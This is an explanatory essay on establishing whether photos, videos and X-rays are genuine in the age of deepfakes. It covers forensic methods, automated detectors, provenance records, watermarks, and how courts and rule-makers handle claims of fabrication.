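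Shadows allow one such check. The examiner draws a straight line from a point on an object, such as the top of a post, through the matching point on its shadow, and does the same for other objects. If the sun or a single lamp lit the scene, all the lines should pass through one point, which may lie far outside the picture. She can also check buildings, because edges that are parallel in reality, such as rows of bricks, converge on a single vanishing point in a photograph. If the rows on one flat wall converge on different points, no ordinary camera took that picture. She has to allow for lens distortion, though, and a blurred shadow may leave her unsure where to draw the line.

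Sensor noise can link a picture to a particular camera. A camera's sensor has millions of light-sensitive elements, and each responds slightly differently to the same light. The examiner takes many pictures with the camera, removes the scene content as far as possible and averages what is left. This gives her a fixed pattern to look for in the disputed picture. If most of the picture has the pattern but one face lacks it, somebody may have pasted in the face. To link a picture to a camera, she needs the camera or other pictures taken with it.

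Compression leaves traces too. To save a photograph in the common JPEG format, software divides it into blocks of eight by eight pixels and rounds off the fine detail in each block. Saving it again rounds the detail a second time, which leaves recognisable regularities in the image data. A pasted area may have different traces from its surroundings because it has been through a different series of saves. Social media sites usually compress uploaded pictures again, which can destroy the earlier traces.

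Scientific American's *The new forensic science of proving what's real* combines such methods in an imagined murder case set in 2030. In a surveillance video, the gunman's jacket and the wall behind him have coarse digital noise, but his face is slightly smoother, and the outline of his jaw jitters. The examiner then visits the alley and calculates from the camera's height and angle that the gunman is three inches taller than the accused man. Somebody has put the accused man's face on another person's body. The forger could have corrected the noise with better software, but to correct the height he would have had to know the camera's position and distort the whole body to match.

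### Farid and the missile

In March 2026, Farid received a video that appeared to show an American missile hitting a school in Iran, where more than 150 people had died. Saslow's newspaper profile, *The World's Leading Deepfake Expert No Longer Trusts His Own Eyes*, reports that he had looked at dozens of convincing fake war videos in the previous few days. When he first watched this one, he was nearly certain it was fake too.

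He then went through it frame by frame. Respekt's *Přední světový odborník na deepfake už nevěří vlastním očím* (2026), a Czech translation of the profile, describes what he found. The camera shook like a phone in an amateur's hand, and the geometry of the shadows was right. The sound of the explosion came shortly after the impact, and the delay matched the speed of sound. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so a person filming from 680 metres away should hear a blast two seconds after seeing it.

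The Online Citizen's *US Tomahawk missile linked to Iran school strike* (2026) reports another check, which Farid made for the *Washington Post*. He plotted the missile's path and found that it was straight. A straight path would be hard to fake because a forger would have to shift the missile in every frame by just enough to cancel out the camera's shaking. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, found no signs of AI generation either, and neither expert found other evidence of fabrication. Eight munitions experts identified the missile as a Tomahawk.

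Farid's first impression was therefore a false alarm, and measurement corrected it. His suspicion was understandable, since most of the war videos he was seeing were probably fake. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026) gives his estimate that half of widely viewed online content is fake. But a person who expects fakes also tends to doubt genuine videos, as happened here to the most experienced examiner in the field.

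Farid stopped trusting his own eyes in the six months before a profile of him appeared in June 2026, according to an excerpt in beSpacific's *The World's Leading Deepfake Expert No Longer Trusts His Own Eyes*. He expects the problem to get worse, and Schaper's *World's Best Deepfake Expert Can't Detect AI Videos* quotes his prediction that our visual system will be "utterly useless" within a year or two. Schaper's headline goes too far, however, because in the same profile Farid had given up on perceptual verification but was still confident that he could solve almost any case if he had enough time.

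Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reports that deepfakes now evade some of the tools he created. His confidence is also his own estimate, and his company, GetReal, sells detection software. The missile video gives him some support, because several unrelated checks produced the same result. But the checks prove less if more fakes can pass them all, and more will as video generators get better at imitating physics.

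Time is the other difficulty. Farid puts the half-life of an average social media post at under 90 seconds and thinks it is all more or less over within 20 minutes. More than a million people had seen the missile video before he finished examining it. People scrolling through their phones won't wait a week for an answer, as an insurance company can.

Live calls may be easier to check than files. In Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, Farid explains that someone faking a video call has to generate it in real time, while an examiner can wait five seconds and collect hundreds of frames. A forger making a file can work all day and send only his best attempt. Farid also helped invent tools that measure tiny changes in skin colour as the heart pumps blood through a speaker's face. He has found that a synthetic face may show no heartbeat, though a developer who knows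 about the test could try to add one.

### Perception, inference or instrument?

Watching a clip in slow motion is still perception, since the examiner is only getting a better look at what is there. Farid inferred his conclusion from the sound delay, relying on beliefs about how fast sound travels and roughly how far away the camera was. If he had lost his justification for those beliefs, he would have had to give up the conclusion. The heartbeat test relies on an instrument, because nobody can see such small changes in colour. It resembles Pryor's fuel gauge example, in which the driver's belief about his petrol depends on what he knows about gauges. Matching sensor noise also relies on an instrument, but the examiner then has to infer what the match means.

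These categories can overlap in practice. An examiner who has drawn thousands of shadow lines may come to see at a glance that a shadow is wrong. On Ransom's account, that belief could be immediately justified. But she should still draw the lines, because Farid's first impression of the missile video also came from long experience.

An expert can pass on an inference more easily than an impression. Farid says that in court he shows the judge and jury the specific fault he found, rather than calling something fake "because the computer told me so". A juror with a ruler can check whether the shadow lines meet, so this evidence is much less esoteric, in Goldman's sense, than "it looks fake to me". Sensor noise is harder for a juror to assess, because she can look at the examiner's score but must take someone's word that scores like it are rare in pictures from other cameras.

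Except for visiting the alley and comparing sensor noise with a particular camera, these methods use only the file, so they can't extract more information about the event than the file contains. But they can extract far more than a glance does, which is enough to give a forensic examiner an advantage over a layperson and over a radiologist who judges by appearance.

### Programs that look for fakes

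An automated detector is a program that estimates whether an item is synthetic. Some detectors learn from labelled examples of real and synthetic images. People can also ask a general AI model, such as a chatbot, whether an image is real.

Tan and colleagues tested four general models and three free specialist detectors on all the SLED-1400 images, which laypeople had found hard to judge. Researchers had developed the detectors between 2020 and 2023.

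| Program | Kind | Share of all fakes caught | Share caught from the strongest generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 57.8% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General | 53.8% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | General | 32.2% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | General | 32.4% | 1.0% |
| ViT-Det | Specialist | 9.2% | 11.0% |
| CNNDetect | Specialist | 1.2% | 0% |
| UnivFD | Specialist | 0% | 0% |

On average, the general models classified 94.1% of the strongest generator's images as real. They also classified every real photograph as real, so a result of "real" is almost no help in telling a photograph from one of that generator's images. The likelihood ratio in favour of the image being real is 1 divided by 0.941, or about 1.06.

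The lack of false alarms also offers only limited reassurance, because the test included just 200 real photographs. A program with a false alarm rate of up to about 1.5% would still have a reasonable chance of making no mistakes on them. Suppose a hospital used a program with that rate to check 100,000 images, 100 of them fake. If it caught 44% of the fakes, the average for the general models, it would flag 44 fakes and about 1,500 genuine images.

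Using several models adds little, because they miss the same images. All four missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, compared with about 10% if their errors were independent. Approval by all four therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.6 instead of about 10. The models' confidence ratings were also misleading. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it rated its confidence 5 out of 7, but only 29% of the time when it gave a rating of 7.

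But the models distinguished synthetic images from real ones better than their verdicts alone showed. Tan and colleagues combined each verdict with its stated confidence to rank the images by how likely they were to be synthetic, according to the model. Gemini 3 Flash ranked a synthetic image above a real one 81% of the time, compared with 69% for laypeople. The models' threshold for calling an image synthetic was very high. An insurer could lower it to catch more fakes, but would also get some false alarms.

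The models' explanations were not much help. When GPT-5.1 called an image real, 96% of its explanations were stock phrases about natural textures or the absence of visible faults. One synthetic image showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. A participant rejected it, reasoning that nobody would serve burnt toast like that, but all four models confidently called it real.

These results don't show that every detector will fail. Aczel and colleagues found that a detector was nearly perfect on most sets of images after they retrained it on fakes from the same generator. The specialist programs in Tan's test were older than the generators, and the test included no commercial products. The general models date from late 2025 and have successors, but the generators have successors too. A detector's error rate therefore depends on the generator, so a buyer should ask which generators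 it was tested against and how recent they were.

People who work on disinformation have little confidence in detectors. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *The Verification Crisis*, surveyed 21 researchers, policymakers and others in the second half of 2025. Respondents rated technical detection at about 3.4 out of 7, the lowest of five possible remedies, and preferred standards for recording where items come from. The sample was small and hand-picked, and the survey measured opinions of detectors rather than their accuracy.

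### A signed record, step by step

A provenance record avoids the need to judge whether an item looks genuine. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), founded in 2021, whose records are called Content Credentials. For a photograph, the process works roughly like this:

1. The camera computes a hash of the picture, a short string of characters that depends on all the data. Changing even one pixel produces a completely different hash.
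2. It adds statements about the picture's origin, such as the device and the time.
3. It signs the hash and the statements with a secret key. A certificate links the matching public key to whoever is responsible for the signature, such as the manufacturer.
4. If somebody edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed entry that lists the changes and refers back to the earlier record.
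5. The recipient's software computes the hash again, checks the signatures with the public keys and checks whether the certificates come from an issuer it trusts.

If the final check succeeds and nobody has stolen the key, the file hasn't changed since the last signature, and the named signer signed it. The record is therefore evidence about the file's history, but not about whether the scene was real. In *Scientific American*'s imagined murder case, the forger plays his fake video on a screen and films it with a phone that signs its recordings. The signature is valid because the phone did record what was in front of it.

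The same applies to a signed X-ray. The signature could prove that a particular machine at a particular clinic made the image on Tuesday and that nobody has altered it since. If a hacker added a fracture afterwards, the check would fail. But if the claimant sent a friend with a broken wrist to be X-rayed under the claimant's name, the signature would still be valid, so someone at the clinic has to check who the patient is.

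A missing record proves very little at present because files lose their records easily. Wu and colleagues note that converting a file or taking a screenshot can remove the record. In a 2025 test by the *Washington Post*, journalists uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to several major platforms, and all of them removed the data.

Suppose that 95% of genuine pictures and 99% of fakes arrive without a record. A missing record then multiplies the odds of a fake by only 1.04. If nearly all cameras and websites kept the records, so that only 10% of genuine pictures lacked one, a missing record would multiply those odds by about 10. How strongly a missing record suggests a fake therefore depends on how many other people use the system.

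### Watermarks

An invisible watermark is a statistical pattern in an image's pixels. A participating generator adds it while producing the image, by making small changes that people can't see but matching software can recognise. Google's version is called SynthID. Unlike a separate record attached to the file, a watermark can survive a screenshot, although heavy compression or filming a screen may damage it.

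If the software finds a clear watermark, a participating AI tool very probably made or altered the image. Wu and colleagues mention that in July 2026 Google's detector helped expose a fake photograph of a US senator in hospital. But a watermark doesn't show how much of the image is synthetic. Someone could ask an AI tool to remove a stain from a genuine photograph, and the result might carry the same mark as an invented scene. A dishonest person could do this to make a genuine photograph look suspect.

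The absence of a watermark is weak evidence that an image is genuine. Tan and colleagues point out that people can run many generators on their own computers without adding a watermark. A forger can also make a picture with a strong commercial generator and then have a second program repaint it slightly, which removes the watermark without visibly changing the picture. Wu and colleagues cite MarkNull, a removal method that researchers presented in August 2026. Watermarks therefore help detect images made by careless forgers and by people who never meant to deceive anyone, but they are much less likely to expose a determined forger.

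### Chain of custody

A chain of custody is a record of who has held an item and what they did with it. In the imagined murder case, the examiner receives a sealed USB drive with a written statement that includes the file's hash. She connects the drive through a device that stops her computer from changing anything on it, and recomputes the hash. The hashes match, so she has the file that the police logged. She then makes a working copy, confirms that it has the same hash and locks away the original.

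These steps protect the evidence from accidents and tampering after the police logged it, but they don't show what happened to it before then. The police had downloaded the video from a social platform weeks after the murder, so the chain of custody began after the forger had finished. If investigators had copied the recording directly from the security camera's storage, the chain would have begun with the recording itself.

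Hospitals are in a better position because they make most of their own images. Wu and colleagues recommend that hospitals keep a secure or logged link from each scan to the machine that took it, the patient's record and any later processing. This would protect a radiologist from planted files much better than a warning to look carefully. It would help an insurer less if the file arrives by email, unless the clinic gives the insurer access to its log.

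### Adoption and the European rules

Several large companies now use these systems. According to Wu and colleagues, OpenAI adds both Content Credentials and SynthID watermarks to the images it generates and offers a service for checking supported images, while Google uses SynthID in its image models. Since May 2026, YouTube has automatically labelled the synthetic videos it detects if the uploader hasn't disclosed them. *Scientific American* reports that Truepic and Qualcomm have developed ways for phones and cameras to sign pictures as they take them. Coverage is still patchy, though, and a picture can lose its record at any step between the camera and the viewer.

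Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide AI generators to add machine-readable marks to their output, and has generally required organisations that publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. Systems already on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June and guidelines on 20 July. China has required both visible and hidden labels since September 2025.

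Such laws should make ordinary synthetic images easier to recognise. They will have less effect on fraud, because someone willing to forge an X-ray will also be willing to remove a mark. A mark also doesn't show whether a claim is true. Wu and colleagues describe a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing that carried an AI label. The authorities still detained the person who published it, because it presented a false emergency as real.

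### Who has to be trusted now?

Checking a digital signature takes no expertise. The claims handler's computer can do it as well as Ruth's, so she has no advantage over him in that part of judging authenticity. Both depend on the people who built the X-ray machine, protect its secret key, issue the certificates and maintain the clinic's records. Habgood-Coote would say that people who use recordings have always depended on others in this way. But they can now find out more easily whom they depend on.

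Goldman's questions about experts are useful here too. The handler can ask whether a manufacturer's keys have ever leaked and whether the organisation that signed a file has an interest in the dispute. A hospital's signature on a scan is good evidence in a claim against a car insurer, but weaker if a patient is suing the hospital and the hospital controls the scan, the log and the key. Rini valued recordings because they could settle a dispute between two people's accounts, but this scan isn't independent of one of the parties.

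Errors may also become rarer but affect more files at once. A radiologist who accepts a fake is wrong about one scan, but a thief who steals a manufacturer's signing key can sign any number of fakes, and they will all pass the check until someone discovers the theft and cancels the certificate. Until then, several files signed with that key would not corroborate one another.

The forensic examiner still has an advantage, because she can find faults in an unsigned file, recognise that a phone filmed a screen, and explain what a record leaves out. The radiologist recovers hers if reliable records show that a scan came from a known machine and a known patient. She then no longer has to judge by eye whether the scan is genuine, and her training in reading scans is as valuable as before. She can also compare the scan with the patient's earlier ones, which might reveal that a friend took his place.

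Farid himself doesn't rely only on forensic analysis. Someone once cloned his voice and called a lawyer working with him on a sensitive case, and the call appeared to come from Farid's number. The lawyer became suspicious and called Farid back, and they agreed on a code word for the rest of the case. Farid also has a code word with his wife.

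## What happens to trust in genuine evidence, and how do courts respond?

Suppose the clip of the minister taking an envelope of cash is genuine. Thirty years ago he might have offered an innocent explanation for the envelope, but now he can say that the clip is a deepfake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the "liar's dividend". He needs only an audience that knows good fakes exist. During the 2024 US election campaign, Donald Trump falsely claimed that photographs of the huge crowds at Kamala Harris's rallies were fake (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, *Deepest Fakes*, 2026).

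### Does it work?

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. They showed participants stories about real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. Some responses suggested that it is hard to know what to believe. Others tried to rally the politician's supporters against his opponents.

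Both kinds of false claim raised support for the politician across party lines. In *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, a research brief on the study, Williamson notes that a politician kept more support by claiming "fake news" than by apologising or staying silent. But the claims worked mainly against written reports and had little effect against video. They didn't reduce people's general trust in the media, and in one experiment a fact-check could remove the politician's gain in support.

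The result for video may not last. Schiff and colleagues published the study in February 2024, when few people had seen a convincing fake video. If participants believed the videos because they thought video was hard to fake, the same denials could work better today. Researchers should repeat the experiment with people who know what current generators can do.

A bare denial deserves little weight, however common fakes are. If everyone in a fake clip says it is fake, but only one in five people in genuine clips says the same, a denial is five times as likely when the clip is fake. If 19 in 20 people in genuine clips say it too, the ratio falls to about 1.05. The more often liars use this defence, the less it should persuade anyone. This also hurts innocent people, because their true denials become worth no more than false ones.

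Warnings about fakes can also make people doubt genuine items. The closest evidence comes from detection tests, in which some kinds of training also made people more suspicious of real faces, and laypeople looking for fakes rejected many real photographs and receipts. But outside a test, most people don't check every receipt for forgery. These results suggest that people still trust most recordings, but that a person with something to hide can more easily raise doubts about a particular one.

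### When is general distrust reasonable?

The philosopher Taylor Matthews worries that deepfakes will encourage a vice he calls intellectual cynicism. Matthews and Kidd, in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Deepfakes*, describe two forms. A mild cynic gives online videos less credit than they deserve as a source of knowledge. A strong cynic generalizes hastily about videos, for example after hearing about a few fakes. Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, likewise warns that societies could drift into credulity, where people believe convincing fakes, or into cynicism, where they believe nothing, including what is true.

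A person who suspends judgement about every video will never believe a fake, but Matthews and Kidd call this a counsel of despair because she will also miss what the genuine videos could have taught her. For example, if a voter sees 100 clips of politicians misbehaving and 90 are genuine, suspending judgement about them all protects her from 10 fakes but stops her learning from the other 90.

| What the voter does | False beliefs if 90 clips are genuine | False beliefs if 10 clips are genuine |
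|---|---|---|
| Believes every clip | 10 | 90 |
| Suspends judgement about every clip | 0 | 0 |
| Assumes every clip is fake | 90 | 10 |

Suspending judgement looks best in the table only because the table leaves out what she fails to learn, including the 90 real scandals in the first case. Assuming that every clip is fake needs evidence, like any other belief, even though it may feel like caution.

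General distrust of a channel is therefore reasonable when fakes are common and viewers can't check what they see, as with anonymous accounts in the first hours of a war. The strong cynic is wrong to extend that distrust to a broadcaster that has sent someone to meet the person who filmed a clip.

Matthews and Kidd also consider whether some vices might become virtues in a hostile environment. Heather Battaly has argued that closed-mindedness can be a virtue where falsehoods are everywhere, because it protects a person's few true beliefs, but it protects false beliefs just as well. Supporters who refuse to consider any clip of the minister will go on thinking he is honest whether or not he took the money. Matthews and Kidd's milder suggestion, that care and restraint may matter more than they used to, avoids this problem.

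The two kinds of error also hurt different people. Believing a fake harms the person it depicts, while rejecting a genuine recording often harms someone who was relying on it, such as the victim of a crime. Ferrara uses the phrase "epistemic tax" for the extra expense and delay of proving things that people would once have accepted.

### How a recording gets into court

A court has to admit a recording or exclude it, and either decision helps one side. In US federal courts, the party offering a recording must first authenticate it under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence by showing that it is what they say it is. The standard is low, because the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the recording genuine. If so, the recording normally goes to the jury, which decides for itself whether it is genuine.

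A party usually authenticates a recording by calling a witness with knowledge of it. Someone who attended a meeting can watch a video of it and testify that it fairly shows what happened. If nobody saw the event, as when a security camera films an empty shop, the party can show that the camera system was reliable.

The witness at the meeting is vouching for the video from memory, so she can say only that it matches what she remembers of the meeting. She would surely notice if a forger had added a fist fight, but she could easily miss one changed word in an hour of conversation. Watching the video might even convince her that she remembered hearing the new word.

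Courts also accept witnesses who didn't see the event. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes *State v. Amyda*, a case under Iowa's similar rule. A woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she was asleep. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. The police never recovered the device that made the video or established the file's history. The defence argued that nobody could vouch for the events and that AI might have produced the video. Its lawyer pointed to well-known deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld the conviction because the details the woman recognised were enough for a jury to find the video genuine.

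A forger with photographs of the room, the woman and the tattoo could have reproduced all these details. But few people could have had such photographs, so her recognition was much better evidence than a realistic appearance would have been. If courts excluded every recording without a known history, the jury would not have seen this one.

Other courts have treated unsupported claims of fakery the same way. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* concludes from a survey of federal judges that an unsupported deepfake objection would fail in most of their courtrooms. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, reports similar advice to Canadian judges, who should neither accept such a claim merely because the technology exists nor dismiss it without consideration. An Ontario court accepted that deepfakes were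 improving but rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage was a deepfake.

### Fakes that reached a court

People have also presented fakes to judges as genuine. Diamantis and colleagues mention a British custody case in which a mother used deepfake audio to make her children's father seem dangerous.

In 2025 the plaintiffs in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in Alameda County, California, made a clumsier attempt. They had no lawyer and submitted a video that appeared to show a witness testifying. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed the witness's flat, disjointed voice, blurred face and repeated expressions, and concluded that the video was a deepfake. She dismissed the whole case as a sanction. The penalty may deter other litigants, but she could identify the fake by looking only because it was poorly made.

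A more convincing fabrication in Texas was apparently not caught that way. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential informant gave the government false audiovisual material, which led to a federal indictment. The government later dropped the case without explaining why on the docket, and the truth came out in open court only at the informant's sentencing for obstruction of justice. It isn't known whether the informant used AI.

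Rule-makers learned of the Texas case because a judge mentioned it in the survey that Esquire Solutions describes. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, conducted the survey in January 2026 and received 931 replies, a 45% response rate. Only 15 judges said that a litigant had challenged a recording or photograph in their court as a deepfake, and most of them had seen it happen once. This is good evidence that such challenges are rare in federal courts, but much weaker evidence that fakes are rare, because the survey wouldn't count a fake that nobody questioned. Fakes may also be more common in state courts. Brinsa cites a Virginia state judge who called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images.

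### Two proposals, neither of them adopted

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal rules, has considered two proposals about AI. One, proposed Rule 707, concerns evidence known to be machine-generated, such as a deepfake detector's score. If a party offered such evidence without an expert witness, the evidence would have to meet the same standards as an expert's opinion, including a reliable method.

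Public comment on Rule 707 ran from August 2025 to February 2026. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports widespread concern about its scope, including a trial lawyers' association's objection that the rule was too broad. In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) recommended no action for the time being. The committee had revised the rule and planned to study it further, along with deepfakes.

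The other proposal, a new Rule 901(c), is about deepfakes themselves. According to Brinsa, a working draft from September 2026 has two steps:

1. The party who says that AI fabricated an item must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to agree. Merely saying "that's fake" isn't enough.
2. The party offering the item must then persuade the judge that it is more likely than not to be authentic. A witness's word will not ordinarily be enough, because a good fake could deceive the witness too.

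If the judge admits the item, the other side can still tell the jury that it is fake.

UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* says that in 2025 the committee decided to keep an earlier version in reserve so it could act quickly if problems arose. The committee discussed the subject again in Boston on 15 October 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026) covered the warnings the committee heard from two technology companies. According to Brinsa, Shira Anderson of OpenAI said she didn't believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images in the future, and Devin Norder of Meta said people couldn't tell media made by recent models from authentic material.

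Neither proposal had become a rule by December 2026. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

The draft handles false denials better than it handles perfect fakes. A guilty defendant who calls a recording a deepfake without offering evidence fails at the first step, but an innocent one may fail there too. If the fake has no flaws, she needs other evidence, such as a phone record that puts her in another town. If she was home alone, she may have none, and the old, low standard will apply to the recording.

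The second step could also exclude genuine recordings. If the defendant in *Amyda* had produced some real evidence of fabrication, the woman's recognition of her room and his tattoo might not have been enough to get the video admitted. The police had no device or file history to support it.

### Can courts treat perfect fakes like lying witnesses?

Diamantis and colleagues argue that most proposals for dealing with deepfakes rest on the mistaken assumption that experts will always be able to find some sign of forgery. They ask what courts should do about "deepest fakes", which cost nothing to make and are indistinguishable from genuine recordings in every respect. Courts that can cope with these can also cope with lesser fakes.

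They expect such fakes because each new detector can help developers improve generators. For example, developers fixed the unnatural blinking of deepfaked faces shortly after researchers discovered it. In predicting this, they assume that generators train against a discriminator. Many newer ones don't, but forgers can still use detectors to choose fakes that escape detection.

Diamantis and colleagues argue that courts already face this problem with spoken testimony, which is easy to fabricate. A practised liar can sound exactly like an honest witness. Courts still hear witnesses, but let the other side question them about their motives, how they know what they claim and whether other evidence contradicts them. Diamantis and colleagues think courts can examine recordings in much the same way, by putting the circumstances before the jury as well as the recording. In the minister's case, a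 lawyer could ask who filmed the clip, how it reached the prosecution and why it starts just before he takes the envelope. They add that courts faced a similar problem when photographs were new, and expect jurors to become better judges of recordings as they learn not to trust them automatically.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks perfect fakes would make trials impossible, but it works best when there is somebody to question. A lawyer can't cross-examine a file, and in *Amyda* nobody who made the recording testified about it. Treating recordings like testimony also has a drawback, which Rini's account of the backstop explains. If a recording is only as reliable as the person vouching for it, it can't settle whether that person is lying.

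The other difficulty is that jurors may be swayed by how real a video looks. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) presents an article by three legal scholars who think the rules rest on an unstated assumption that judges and jurors can tell genuine from synthetic media well enough for the system to work. Diamantis and colleagues can answer that jurors don't need to recognise a fake by sight if they hear enough about where it came from. But jurors would then have to give little weight to a vivid, realistic video when the evidence of its origin was weak. The students who judged websites by their logos and layout suggest that people don't do this naturally, though at trial a lawyer can at least point out the weakness.

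### Should the judge decide?

In *Deepfakes on Trial*, Rebecca Delfino, a professor at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, proposes that the judge, rather than the jury, decide whether a recording is authentic. She imagines that the police arrest you because a sharp surveillance video shows you robbing a shop. You know the video is fake, but your lawyer has to prove it. Delfino thinks the existing rules offer too little help in such a case, and she also fears that lawyers will exploit jurors' suspicions about genuine recordings. Under her proposal, the judge would use witnesses and digital forensics together to decide authenticity, and would instruct the jury on how to use the recording.

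In a later submission to the rules committee, Delfino (2025) warned that witnesses and metadata, the information about a file's origin stored with it, may not reveal AI manipulation. Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* quotes her complaint that the committee had dismissed her proposal "out of hand".

Unlike a jury, a judge can hold a hearing before the trial, order a party to hand over the original file and exclude a fake before any juror sees it. But there is no reason to think she is better at recognising a fake by eye. If her decision were final, mistakenly admitting a fake could be disastrous for an innocent defendant. Draft Rule 901(c) is safer in this respect because the defendant can still ask the jury to reject the evidence.

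Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, thinks the existing rules are good enough. Starling Lab's *This Isn't Our First Rodeo* (2026) summarises a talk in which she pointed out that courts were already dealing with faked double exposures in the 1860s. Judges could become stricter without a new rule, for example by letting witnesses authenticate a video only if they were at the scene. Pfefferkorn also knows of no case of a lawyer knowingly trying to submit a deepfake, and suggests this is because lawyers risk losing their licence for offering evidence they know is false.

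That risk doesn't deter people without lawyers, like the plaintiffs in *Mendones*, or clients who deceive their own lawyers. Judges who let only people at the scene authenticate evidence would also have excluded the woman's testimony in *Amyda*, unless they counted her as present while asleep. Pfefferkorn's strongest point is that a higher standard would be expensive to meet. Cameras that sign their pictures can cost $9,000, and she fears that jurors will come to distrust people who have only an ordinary phone. The people least able to afford a provenance record would then find it hardest to prove their recordings genuine.

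Judges have reported few challenges, so there is a reasonable case for waiting, provided the committee keeps its draft ready. The case would be stronger if someone were also looking for fakes that went unchallenged.

### What an expert witness can still say

Suppose the insurance claim goes to trial, and the insurer's lawyer asks Ruth whether the X-ray is genuine. Rule 702, which governs expert testimony in federal courts, requires an expert's opinion to come from a reliable method, reliably applied. If her method is to look at the image, a lawyer could ask how often radiologists using that method have mistaken synthetic X-rays for real ones. In the most recent large test, they did so more than half the time, which would give a judge good reason to exclude her opinion.

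The expert could still give the opinion that, if the X-ray is of the claimant, his wrist was broken. The technician who took it could then testify that it is of the claimant. Neither would have to claim more than they know, and the other side could question each about their own part.

She could also tell the jurors that a realistic appearance is only weak evidence that an image is genuine. Many may assume that a radiologist would spot a fake X-ray, and she could correct that by citing the published error rates.

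A forensic examiner can be especially useful to a party who has to show that an item may be fake. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the committee, has proposed eight kinds of supporting evidence, including inconsistent timestamps, unexplained compression faults, a missing original file, gaps in the chain of custody and independent evidence that contradicts the item. Brinsa counts at most two that a person could see or hear in the item itself. An examiner who sees nothing wrong with a video can still explain to a judge why a missing original matters or whether a strange timestamp has an innocent cause.

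If the expert finds nothing wrong, she should say so without calling the item genuine. Kodak's technicians did this with the fairy photographs. She should also say how often her tests miss fakes from current generators. If nobody has measured that, she should tell the jury, because otherwise they may take "I found no signs of fabrication" to mean that there was no fabrication.
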